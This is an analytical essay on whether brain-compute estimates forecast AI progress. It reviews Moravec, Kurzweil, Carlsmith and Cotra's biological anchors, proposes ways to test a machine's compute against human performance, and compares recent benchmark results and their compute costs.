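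Blackwell Ultra is a more extreme case, with about 1.5e16 operations per second at four bits but only about 1e12 at 64 bits. That puts it above most estimates of the brain at four bits and far below them at 64. If 8-bit numbers are adequate for a synapse, as Carlsmith guessed, the low-precision ratings are more relevant. But a forecaster has to use the same precision for the brain and the machine, and neither Moravec nor Kurzweil specified one.

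### Did capability follow?

Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of 1e14 operations per second in 2005 and Kurzweil's 1e16 in 2011, but little happened in AI as a result. Moravec had expected this. In 1998 the fastest computers performed a few trillion operations per second (Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gives 1.5e12) and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought nobody would use such a machine to produce one artificial person when real people were so much cheaper, and that AI research would have to wait for the price to fall.

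His argument fits what happened next fairly well. In 2012 the image classifier AlexNet, trained on two consumer graphics cards with mostly decades-old methods, far outperformed its rivals. Cheap processors let researchers try those methods on a much larger scale. AI was improving quickly by 2020, when a $700 card reached 1e14 operations per second and OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on almost any subject.

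But the best systems of the 2020s came from companies that spent many millions of dollars on thousands of chips at once, not from people experimenting on $1,000 computers. This is close to the use of expensive hardware that Moravec had thought unlikely. The companies were willing to pay because a trained system can serve millions of customers, while Moravec had compared one expensive machine with one human worker.

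Kurzweil's prediction about where the software would come from has been less accurate. No one has emulated a human brain, and the software behind recent AI came from training large networks on text, images and other data. If a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, he will be right about the date, but scanning and copying brains will have contributed little to the result.

### From running a brain to training a machine

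Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain's speed with that of a finished machine, but machine learning is usually limited more by the total computing used to create the system. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998. He expected factories to use supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer to learn from large sets of examples, then copy the results into every robot.

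Running compute is a rate, in FLOP/s, while training compute is a total, in FLOP. For a language model, developers estimate the total as:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Google's PaLM (2022) had 5.4e11 parameters and learned from 7.8e11 tokens, so its training took about 6 × 5.4e11 × 7.8e11 ≈ 2.5e24 FLOP.

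To get a comparable total for a person, we can treat growing up as the brain's training. Thirty-two years is about 1e9 seconds. If the brain's work takes 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess, then:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

PaLM had already passed this total of 1e24 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train, 20 times that total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed could perform 1e24 FLOP in about seven hours.

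| Assumed F, in FLOP/s | Computing in 1e9 seconds | Has any training run used this much? |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 FLOP | yes, before 2020 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 FLOP | yes, by 2022 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 FLOP | yes, by 2025, on Epoch AI's estimates |
| 1e21 | 1e30 FLOP | no |

GPT-4 did well in many written examinations, but it could not reliably complete computer tasks that take a skilled person an hour. So even 20 times 1e24 FLOP was not enough for human-level AI with the methods of 2023. Forecasters who expected human-level AI as soon as training runs reached a lifetime's worth of computing were wrong, unless F is well above 1e15.

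No single failure can refute the claim that 1e24 FLOP is enough with the right method. If Carlsmith's figure is right, a growing child learns by such a method. Children learn language from perhaps a few hundred million words, thousands of times fewer than the largest models use. But evolution shaped the brain's wiring and its ways of learning over hundreds of millions of years, while a network begins with random parameters. The lifetime calculation leaves out whatever computing it would take to replace what evolution provided.

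### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for these gaps. She forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model, usually called Bio Anchors, has four inputs: the training compute needed with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of computing, and how much developers are willing to spend. Open Philanthropy had wanted Carlsmith's brain figure partly to help estimate training costs. Cotra multiplied his 1e15 FLOP/s by ten because she assumed that a machine would be less efficient than the brain.

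She didn't know how much training would be needed, so she used several biological quantities as reference points and weighted each one. The sizes below are rounded.

| Anchor | What it measures | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while growing up | 1e24, before upward adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 1e30 to 1e33 | 20% |
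| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, on tasks of hours to weeks | 1e33 to 1e36 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, on tasks of months to years | 1e36 to 1e39 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | about 1e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | about 1e41 | 10% |

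The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that none of these would be enough.

For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra estimated the computing needed for training by multiplying three numbers. The first is the computing a brain-sized model would use for each second of experience, about 1e16 FLOP. The second is the number of training examples it would need, which she estimated at very roughly 1e14 from the way existing networks improved with more data. The third is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. If one second is enough, training takes 1e16 × 1e14 = 1e30 FLOP. If the model has to work on a project for a day, each example takes nearly 100,000 times as much computing.

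The evolution anchor multiplies the computation of all the animals alive at a typical moment, about 1e25 FLOP/s, by about 1e16 seconds. Nearly all of that computation comes from tiny worms, because there are so many of them. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the anchor as 1e45 in a later article, but Cotra's figure is close to 1e41.

Cotra combined the anchors with her forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms. According to Alexander (2022), *Biological Anchors* put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median date to 2040.

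### Does the brain's consumption constrain a machine?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected both this method and Moravec's. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because machines use energy so differently from brains. He argued that machines also use computation differently, so he saw no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive when computers matched the brain's computing power.

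He also thought that the amount of computing needed depends on how much people know about building minds, so it changes as that knowledge grows. A designer who understood intelligence thoroughly might need far less computing than the brain, while one who understood very little might need far more. For example, a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times per second, so the brain must do most of its work in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence in that time, so it can use some methods that are useless to a brain.

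The energy comparison goes too far, because developers have found that neural networks improve predictably with training compute across many orders of magnitude, and nothing similar holds for a computer's power supply. A forecaster therefore has some reason to extrapolate computing rather than watts. But Yudkowsky is right that this relationship contains no information about the brain. Forecasters can use it to estimate how much a network improves with ten times the computing, but not whether it reaches human level at 1e24, 1e30 or 1e36 FLOP.

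Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but defended a more modest use of the method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued from the anchors that even crude training, with no great new insight, would probably become affordable within the century, and that finding a better way first would only bring the date forward. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objected that Yudkowsky had presented the model as assuming that today's machine learning would be the route to transformative AI.

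Karnofsky's *Replies to Ancient Tweets* checks how far the bound depends on optimistic hardware trends. Matthew Barnett had objected that computing was getting cheaper more slowly than Cotra assumed, with computing power per dollar doubling about every 3.5 years. Cotra's report includes a cautious version that uses this doubling time and caps hardware efficiency at 10,000 times the 2020 level. That version still gives a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, and only the evolution anchor on its own gives a lower chance.

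Yudkowsky answered that a bound of this kind shouldn't also serve as a best guess. If new methods will predictably arrive before brute-force training becomes affordable, the median date should be earlier than the model's, and Cotra had published a median of 2052. His argument seems correct, and Cotra later moved her median to 2040, in the direction he expected. The argument doesn't undermine Karnofsky's use of the model, since a person who believed in 2020 that human-level AI was centuries away still had good reason to reconsider.

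The evolution anchor is also a less firm bound than it seems, because it counts only the computing done in nervous systems. A developer who had to repeat evolution would need to simulate the animals' environment too, and that could take more computing than their brains.

### Which inputs proved wrong

By 2025, five years of data were available to compare with Cotra's inputs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) draws on John Crox's review of Tom Davidson's 2023 update to the model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. To check the updated model's assumptions, Crox compared its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and projections.

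| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together, or "effective compute" | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 comes from dividing the model's total by its algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, but their larger error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same performance from less training.

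Cotra had said that this was the input she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that in 2019 the best image classifier needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, an improvement of about 1.7 times per year. She lowered this to 1.3 because she reasoned that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on the abilities that transformative AI would need. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The rest of the gap exists because her data showed 1.7 rather than 3.0. Alexander attributes the low figure in the data to the choice of task, because later research found that algorithmic progress can appear ten times slower on an easy task than on a hard one, where there is more left to improve.

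The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows each year. Alexander puts the computing needed for human-level AI about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's, which was about 1e23 FLOP. At 3.6 times per year, effective compute takes 22 years to grow that much, which gives 2042. At 10.7 times per year, it takes 12 years, which gives 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 2033, and correcting only the growth in training compute gives 2038. These dates assume steady growth, but Cotra expected growth to slow, so her own median was later.

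Using all of Epoch AI's numbers, Crox found that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030. Alexander regards this as a near success because it matches what many people in the field now expect. But this only compares the prediction with other predictions. Many of those people formed their views from the same trends in computing and algorithms, and some used Cotra's model, so their predictions would agree with Davidson's model even if all of them were wrong.

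*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives Cotra less credit, arguing that the hard part of the forecast was estimating how much computing human-level AI needs, and that her estimate was badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised her model, kept its structure but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates. Alexander answers that the anchors hardly mattered, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out and a model that keeps only the medium-horizon network gives almost the same dates.

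That answer supports the forecast without supporting the biological estimates behind it. If the anchors can be so far apart and still average out to a plausible number, the forecast depends on how Cotra weighted them, and she chose the weights by judgement. Alexander himself says it is hard to tell whether the method worked or she was lucky. Her critics can't yet show that the central estimate was wrong either, because nobody knows how much computing power is needed for a system that everyone would accept as transformative.

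AI systems now complete tasks that take a person seconds or minutes, and Alexander concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because those systems have not been transformative. This comparison is loose because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs to learn from each example, while the published time horizons are the length of tasks a finished model can do. A model trained on short examples might still carry out long tasks.

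Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified much of the problem in 2022. He expected faster algorithmic progress and objected that the model used a single value for each growth rate, as if it were known. The model therefore gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Using a range of rates would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended on them.

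### Could a correct date confirm the brain figure?

Every forecast of this kind adds two unknowns:

year of human-level AI = year that hardware reaches F + years until the software exists

A correct arrival date can confirm only the sum of the year the hardware became available and the number of years the software took. If a machine that everyone accepts as human-level appeared in 2029, that would fit F = 1e14 on a cheap graphics card, reached in 2020, with nine years for the software. It would also fit F = 1e15 on a single H100 or F = 1e18 on the fastest supercomputer, both reached in 2022, with seven years for the software. These values of F differ by a factor of up to 10,000, and we couldn't tell from the arrival date which is right.

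Hardware has improved so quickly that even large errors in F have little effect on a forecast's date. The fastest supercomputer went from 1e13 to 1e18 FLOP/s in 20 years, or about four years for each factor of ten. If Moravec's estimate for the retina had been ten times too low, his date would have been off by only about four years. His success in predicting the hardware is therefore better evidence that the chip industry improved steadily than that he was right about the brain.

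The past decade gives much stronger support to a different claim, that AI improves as developers train it with more computing and better algorithms. Moravec deserves credit for insisting on the importance of computing when McCarthy and many others thought that existing machines were fast enough. But someone who knew nothing about the brain could have made the same prediction by plotting AI performance against the computing used. The estimate of the brain's computing power adds only the point on that graph at which AI is supposed to reach human level.

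To test that point, researchers would need to measure how much computing power a machine with the full range of human abilities uses. A machine that ran on 1e15 FLOP/s or less would confirm Carlsmith's judgement that this much is enough, but one that needed more would not refute it.

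## What would a fair test of a machine against the brain measure?

A direct test could reveal more about F than the date of a forecast can. Testers would give a machine tasks that people can do, record how much computing it uses, and compare its results with people's results. They could then check whether F FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and whether it is necessary, meaning that no machine can match the brain with less.

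| Machine's computing power | Does it do every task? | "F is enough" | "F is necessary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than F | Yes | Confirmed | Refuted |
| Exactly F | Yes | Confirmed | Still open |
| More than F | Yes | Still open | Still open |
| Any amount | No | Still open, because the software may be at fault | Still open |

No result in the table refutes "F is enough", because the claim is true if even one suitable program could exist, whether or not anyone ever writes it. To refute it, a critic would have to rule out every possible program. People fail such tests too, and rarely because their brains are too small. Carlsmith cites findings that the number of neurons varies by around 10 to 50 percent within a species, and that human brain size varies by up to a factor of two. An adult who fails a Portuguese translation test because they never studied the language therefore has about as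 much computing power as a Portuguese translator.

A forecaster can make the claim refutable by adding a deadline, for example by predicting that F is enough and that the software will exist within ten years of F becoming affordable. If ten years pass without the software, the combined claim is false, though F may still be enough. The failure should lower our confidence in F more if developers were likely to succeed in time, assuming F is enough. Suppose a forecaster is 60 percent sure that F is enough and thinks that, if it is, developers have a 50 percent chance of finding the software by the deadline. A failure should lower the forecaster's confidence in F to 43 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.7). If the forecaster had given developers only a 10 percent chance, it should fall to 57 percent.

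### Capacity, performance and internal workings

A machine could match the brain in how much it can compute, how well it does tasks, or how it works inside, and none of these guarantees the others.

A supercomputer with far more than F FLOP/s and plenty of memory may have at least the capacity of a brain, but without software it can't answer any questions. Conversely, a machine that performs as well as a person may have much less capacity than a brain, because its methods may be more efficient.

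Chess programs show that good performance does not require human methods. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions per second, which no person can do. But chess was the only task at which it matched him. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that nobody had yet built an effective system that could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, set up the pieces and move them during a game.

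Emulation aims to match the brain's internal workings, but that doesn't guarantee performance either. A perfect emulation of a newborn's brain couldn't review a scientific paper, and one of an experienced reviewer's brain would miss the deadline if it ran 120 times slower than real time, as one simulation on the scale of the human brain did.

Researchers also need different evidence to check internal workings. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend comparing a model with recordings not used to build it, and with an animal's responses when an experimenter disturbs particular neurons. They report that the field has no standard criteria for this. When they scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, no model did well on all of them.

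Carlsmith defines F by the tasks a machine can do, so a test of F has to measure performance. Researchers need to measure the machine's internal workings only if they also want to know whether it does the tasks the way the brain does.

### Choosing the tasks and the people

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which people the machine is compared with. One of Carlsmith's example tasks is to get a perfect score within six hours on newly written problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Very few contestants have ever done that. Another of his tasks, reviewing a paper for *Nature*, only requires the machine to do as well as an average reviewer. A machine could equal most working scientists and still fail the mathematics task.

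Under Carlsmith's definition, F has to be enough for each task that any human brain can do, but not for a "superbrain" that is ready to do all of them. Testers may therefore load a different program for each task. But to compare a machine with one versatile worker, they should use a single program throughout, because switching between unfamiliar jobs is part of what that worker's brain does.

Testers should choose the tasks before anyone knows how the machine performs. Otherwise they could pick tasks that machines already do well, as Moravec could when he listed the achievements of robot vision after the fact. They could take a list of all occupations, break each into tasks, and draw tasks at random, giving more weight to those that take up more working hours.

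Random sampling lets testers generalise from the tasks they chose to the ones they didn't. If a machine would fail at a fraction p of all the tasks on the list, its chance of passing n random ones is:

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a machine would fail at a fraction p of the tasks on a list, and testers give it n tasks drawn at random from that list. Its chance of passing them all drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. If a machine passes all of 300 random tasks, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that it would fail at no more than about 1 percent of the list. With 30 tasks, the limit would be about 10 percent. If testers chose the tasks by hand, they couldn't use this formula to estimate the failure rate on the rest of the list.

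People don't succeed at everything either, so testers need to know how often the chosen group completes each task and how long it takes them. Both sides should have the same time limit and the same tools. If the machine can use a spreadsheet, for example, the accountant it is compared with should have one too. If the machine sends part of its problem to another AI system, testers have to add that system's computing to the machine's total.

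The tasks should be new to the machine. With enough memory, a program could store the answer to every possible question and look each one up with hardly any arithmetic. Carlsmith excludes that much memory from his assumptions. A real system can do this on a small scale if its training data included the test questions, and the work would then seem to need far less computing than it does. Testers can prevent this by writing the tasks after training ends.

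Much human work also lasts longer than an examination, and people improve as they do it. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models partly by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. A test could include week-long projects in which early feedback helps with the later parts, or a familiar job whose rules change halfway through. Changing the rules would be useful because, as Zador and colleagues point out, programs that had learned to beat people at video games such as *Breakout* could fail badly after a slight change in the rules, or even in a few pixels.

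Physical work is harder to test fairly, because a robot with plenty of computing power may still fail if its hands are clumsy. Carlsmith counts only the brain's contribution to tasks that also need a body. Testers could isolate that contribution by having people operate the same robot by remote control. If the people succeed at a task and the machine fails, the robot's hands did not cause the failure.

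Testers who leave out physical work should say so and limit their conclusions accordingly. The cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, is heavily involved in controlling movement, so an F that is enough for office work may not be enough for everything the brain does.

### Which computing to count

Testers should count all the computing a machine does between receiving a task and giving its answer, including abandoned drafts, parallel attempts, and any checks it runs to choose among them.

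Leaving out failed attempts can make a weak machine look efficient. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1 percent chance of success. A machine that makes a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it still has to work out which attempt succeeded. If it can do that by itself, it has completed the task, using the computing for all thousand attempts. If a person has to pick out the right answer, the person has done part of the task.

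It is less clear whether a test should count the computing used in training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play only about 180,000. A test that ignored training would leave out most of the computing that made the program good at Go.

People don't start from nothing, though. Zador and colleagues stress that animals are born with most of the skills they need, or can learn them quickly, because evolution and development have prepared them. If testers count the computation used to train the machine, they should also count the computation a person's brain does while growing up, which comes to about 1e24 FLOP over 32 years if the brain's work takes 1e15 FLOP/s. They might also have to count evolution, which Cotra put at about 1e41 FLOP. The person's total could vary by 17 orders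 of magnitude depending on whether testers include evolution.

The comparison also depends on whether it counts operations or energy. GPT-3 took roughly 3e23 FLOP to train, which is less than a person's brain performs in those 32 years, on this estimate of F. But Zador and colleagues put the energy needed to train it at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses less than 6 megawatt-hours in that time, so training GPT-3 took about 180 times as much energy.

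One compromise is to spread the training compute over all the work the system does afterwards. Developers train a model once and can then run many copies, whereas every person has to grow up separately. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2e25 FLOP to train. Training would add about 6e15 FLOP to each second of work if its copies worked a million hours in total, but only 6e12 if they worked a billion. Testers can't know in advance how much work a model will do, so they would have to guess, and the resulting share of training compute could be larger than all the compute they had measured.

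It is better to report training compute separately and leave it out of the comparison with F, because F describes an adult brain. A machine that passes the test using F FLOP/s then shows that F is enough to run such a system, however much compute it took to create. Training compute can be defined as all computing done before the machine receives the task. Everything after that counts as running compute, including any changes the machine makes to its own parameters as it learns.

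### Computing per second of human time

Once testers know how much computing a machine used and how long people took, they can combine the two:

FLOP per second of human time = total FLOP the machine used ÷ seconds a person needs

The result has the same unit as F, so it can be compared with estimates of the brain's computing power. It doesn't depend on the machine's speed. If a machine uses the same number of operations but finishes in six minutes instead of an hour, its score stays the same.

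Mistral Large 4, a language model that the French company Mistral released as a preview on 6 October 2026, can serve as an example. According to Mistral, the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active, or used to process any one token. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes a model with 128 specialised sub-networks that uses four of them at each step, along with one that is always on. It puts the number of active parameters at about 52 billion, but the difference is too small to affect the calculation.

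If each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, the model needs 2 × 4.9e10, or about 1e11, FLOP per token. Now suppose that it processes a million tokens on a task that takes a person one hour:

1e11 FLOP × 1e6 tokens = 1e17 FLOP

1e17 FLOP ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 3e13 FLOP per second of human time

If the model makes a thousand attempts in parallel, the result rises to about 3e16. The million tokens and the thousand attempts are assumptions chosen to show how the measure works. The calculation also assumes that the model succeeds.

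A million tokens may be too few for some work. A Mistral chart comparing coding models has a scale that runs up to 20 million tokens per task. Models with similar results can also differ in how many tokens they use. Mistral reports that its model practically tied with a rival, GLM-5.3, on one index of coding ability while using 47 percent fewer tokens per task. The table shows the result for a one-hour task under different assumptions.

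| Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Total FLOP | FLOP per second of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1e17 | 3e13 |
| 20 million | 1 | 2e18 | 6e14 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1e20 | 3e16 |
| 20 million | 1,000 | 2e21 | 6e17 |

If the model succeeded in a single attempt, the result would support Carlsmith's judgement that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, at least for this task. If it needed a thousand attempts, the result would show only that 3e16 or 6e17 FLOP/s is enough, and testers who recorded only the successful attempt would wrongly count it as support for 1e15.

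A machine also looks more efficient when testers compare it with slower people. If an expert needs one hour for a task and a beginner needs ten, the same 1e17 FLOP comes to 3e13 FLOP per second of the expert's time but only 3e12 per second of the beginner's.

Averaging over many tasks can also mislead. Suppose a machine needs 1e13 FLOP for each second a person takes on 99 tasks, and 1e18 on the hundredth. The average is about 1e16, but a computer with 1e16 FLOP/s couldn't do the last task in the time a person takes. To show that F is enough for the whole set, testers have to compare it with the highest figure.

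The formula leaves out memory and data movement, which can matter more than arithmetic. To produce a million tokens one after another in an hour, Mistral Large 4 would have to generate about 280 per second and read 49 billion parameters for each. At one byte per parameter, it would have to move about 1.4e13 bytes per second. The V100 chip is more than fast enough at arithmetic, with 1e14 FLOP/s, but it can move only about 1e12 bytes per second, and its memory would hold only 3 percent of the model. Processing several tokens together reduces the data moved, but the parameters still have to fit in memory. According to news.at, every example in the model's documentation runs on eight GPUs.

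The estimate of 1e11 FLOP per token also leaves out the arithmetic a language model does to compare each token with earlier ones, which increases as the text gets longer, and the computing done by any search engines or other programs the model used. The formula gives a 4-bit operation the same weight as a 64-bit one. It doesn't measure the quality of the work, so testers can apply it only after establishing that the machine's answer is as good as the person's.

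### The embodied Turing test

People's brains are all about the same size, so a test against people can check an estimate of F at only one brain size. Animal brains vary much more, from 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* to 70 million in a mouse.

Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" for artificial animals. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species. Each species would have its own test. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

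The proposal starts with simple animals and works up through worms, flies, fish and rodents to primates. The simplest tests would check whether an artificial animal moves towards food and away from threats, as nearly all animals do. Harder tests would add skills such as combining sight with smell, finding the way back to a place, and weighing a reward against a danger. Researchers can compare the artificial animals with large collections of recorded behaviour, and they have built virtual bodies with realistic skeletons, muscles and tendons. In 2023, Zador and colleagues judged that no AI system was close to passing.

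The paper's standard is stricter than a test of F needs. A robot that built better dams than any beaver would fail because it would be easy to tell from a beaver, even though it clearly had enough computing power. The paper also describes the goal as matching the skill of living animals, which suits a test of F better. Testers would compare how well the robot's and beavers' dams hold water and how long they take to build.

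Zador and colleagues meant the test as a guide to building better AI, but researchers could also use it to measure computing needs. They could take an artificial animal that passes and reduce its computing power until it fails. The smallest amount that still worked would be enough for that species. They could then repeat this with several species to find out how computing needs grow with brain size.

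The estimates for the human brain imply rough predictions for such an experiment. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for 86 billion neurons, and each neuron accounts for an equal share, then each neuron needs about 12,000 FLOP/s.

| Animal | Neurons | FLOP/s at 12,000 per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 4e6 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 2e9 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 8e11 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1e15 |

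Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 1e14 FLOP/s, more than 100 times the figure in the table. An artificial mouse that passed its test on 1e12 FLOP/s would show that a machine can do what a mouse does with about a hundredth of the computing power the emulation needs. If no artificial mouse passed on less than 1e14 FLOP/s, the higher estimates would look more plausible, though a better program might still succeed with less.

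A fair test would have to count all the computing that controls the body. The virtual fly from Eon Systems moved its legs with separately trained controllers, so counting only its brain model would have left them out. The test should exclude the computing that simulates the body and its surroundings, because a living animal doesn't have to compute the physics of either.

Extrapolating from animals to people would still be risky. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and it is only a convenient assumption that every neuron contributes equally. Zador and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that matching the perception and movement of animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. They quote Moravec, who called abstract thought a "new trick" that works only because much older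 skills of sensing and moving support it.

AI developers have since made much progress in the opposite order. Mistral Large 4 can write and repair software, though nobody first built a machine with the physical skills of a mouse. Animal tests could therefore be a good guide to the computing needed for movement and perception but a poor one for programming or mathematics.

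## How do today's AI systems compare with people, and at what computing cost?

One defence of the computing-equivalence argument is that it is untested, because no machine as powerful as the brain has been tested for human-level performance. When Moravec wrote, that was true of any machine an AI researcher could afford. Whether it is still true depends on how we measure a machine's power and what we count as a test.

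If power means FLOP/s, the claim is out of date under most estimates for the brain. Large language models commonly run on machines with eight H100 chips, which are rated at a combined 8e15 FLOP/s, eight times Carlsmith's best guess for F. Developers routinely compare systems on hardware like this with people. The claim is still true if F is 1e21, because even xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s is rated at only about 1e20 FLOP/s. It is also still true of memory. Eight Blackwell Ultra chips hold about 2.3e12 bytes, while the brain's synapses would need 1e14 to 1e15 at one byte each.

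The claim is harder to dismiss if it means that nobody has shown a machine matching people across their full range of abilities while also measuring how much computing it used. The hardware's rated speed can't replace that measurement, because the same chips serve many customers at once. Each existing test covers only part of the range, and most report either a price or no figure at all, rather than a number of operations.

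### Five minutes of conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange text messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, judges took it for the human in 73 percent of games. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, fooled them in 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judges chose each model less than half the time when it had no character to play.

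The judges were students and paid online participants, and the conversations lasted only five minutes. Kurzweil's public bet on the Turing test calls for two-hour interviews. A machine that passes for a person in small talk may still be unable to do most of what a person does.

This test is unusual because the size of one of the models is public. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so it needs about 8e11 FLOP per token. If it read and wrote 10,000 tokens during a 300-second conversation, it performed about 8e15 FLOP, or 3e13 FLOP per second of conversation. The token count is a guess, but the true count would have to be nearly 40 times as high for the result to reach 1e15 FLOP per second.

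### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment with the controls, work out what counts as winning, and then win a series of levels.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them. This describes the group, and not necessarily each person. Similarly, on the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97 and 98 percent and together solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, matching individual people on that test.

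The newer benchmark also counts how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A machine that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1 percent. The score doesn't count reasoning between moves, so a machine can get full marks however much computing it uses. The Decoder describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's later account uses the median of the players who finished the level. With the median as the baseline, about half of the successful players would score less than full marks.

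When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 percent. Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another. At its highest effort setting in the second setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

The setups differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already shown that these additions can greatly improve scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness,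 but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, instead accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. His rule seems right for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. The 62.7 percent is still the better figure for comparing models from different companies.

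Familiarity with this type of puzzle could also inflate the scores. Opus 5 was the first leading Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over the previous model, Opus 4.8, on a private set of similar games called Witness. Where a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. OpenAI also built Astra after the format was public, so familiarity could have raised its score too, though a 99.9 percent result on hidden games is hard to explain by familiarity alone.

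### Tasks measured by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can do. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

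The measure then reached its upper limit, because METR can find the length at which a model fails half the time only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because several experts must spend days on each one.

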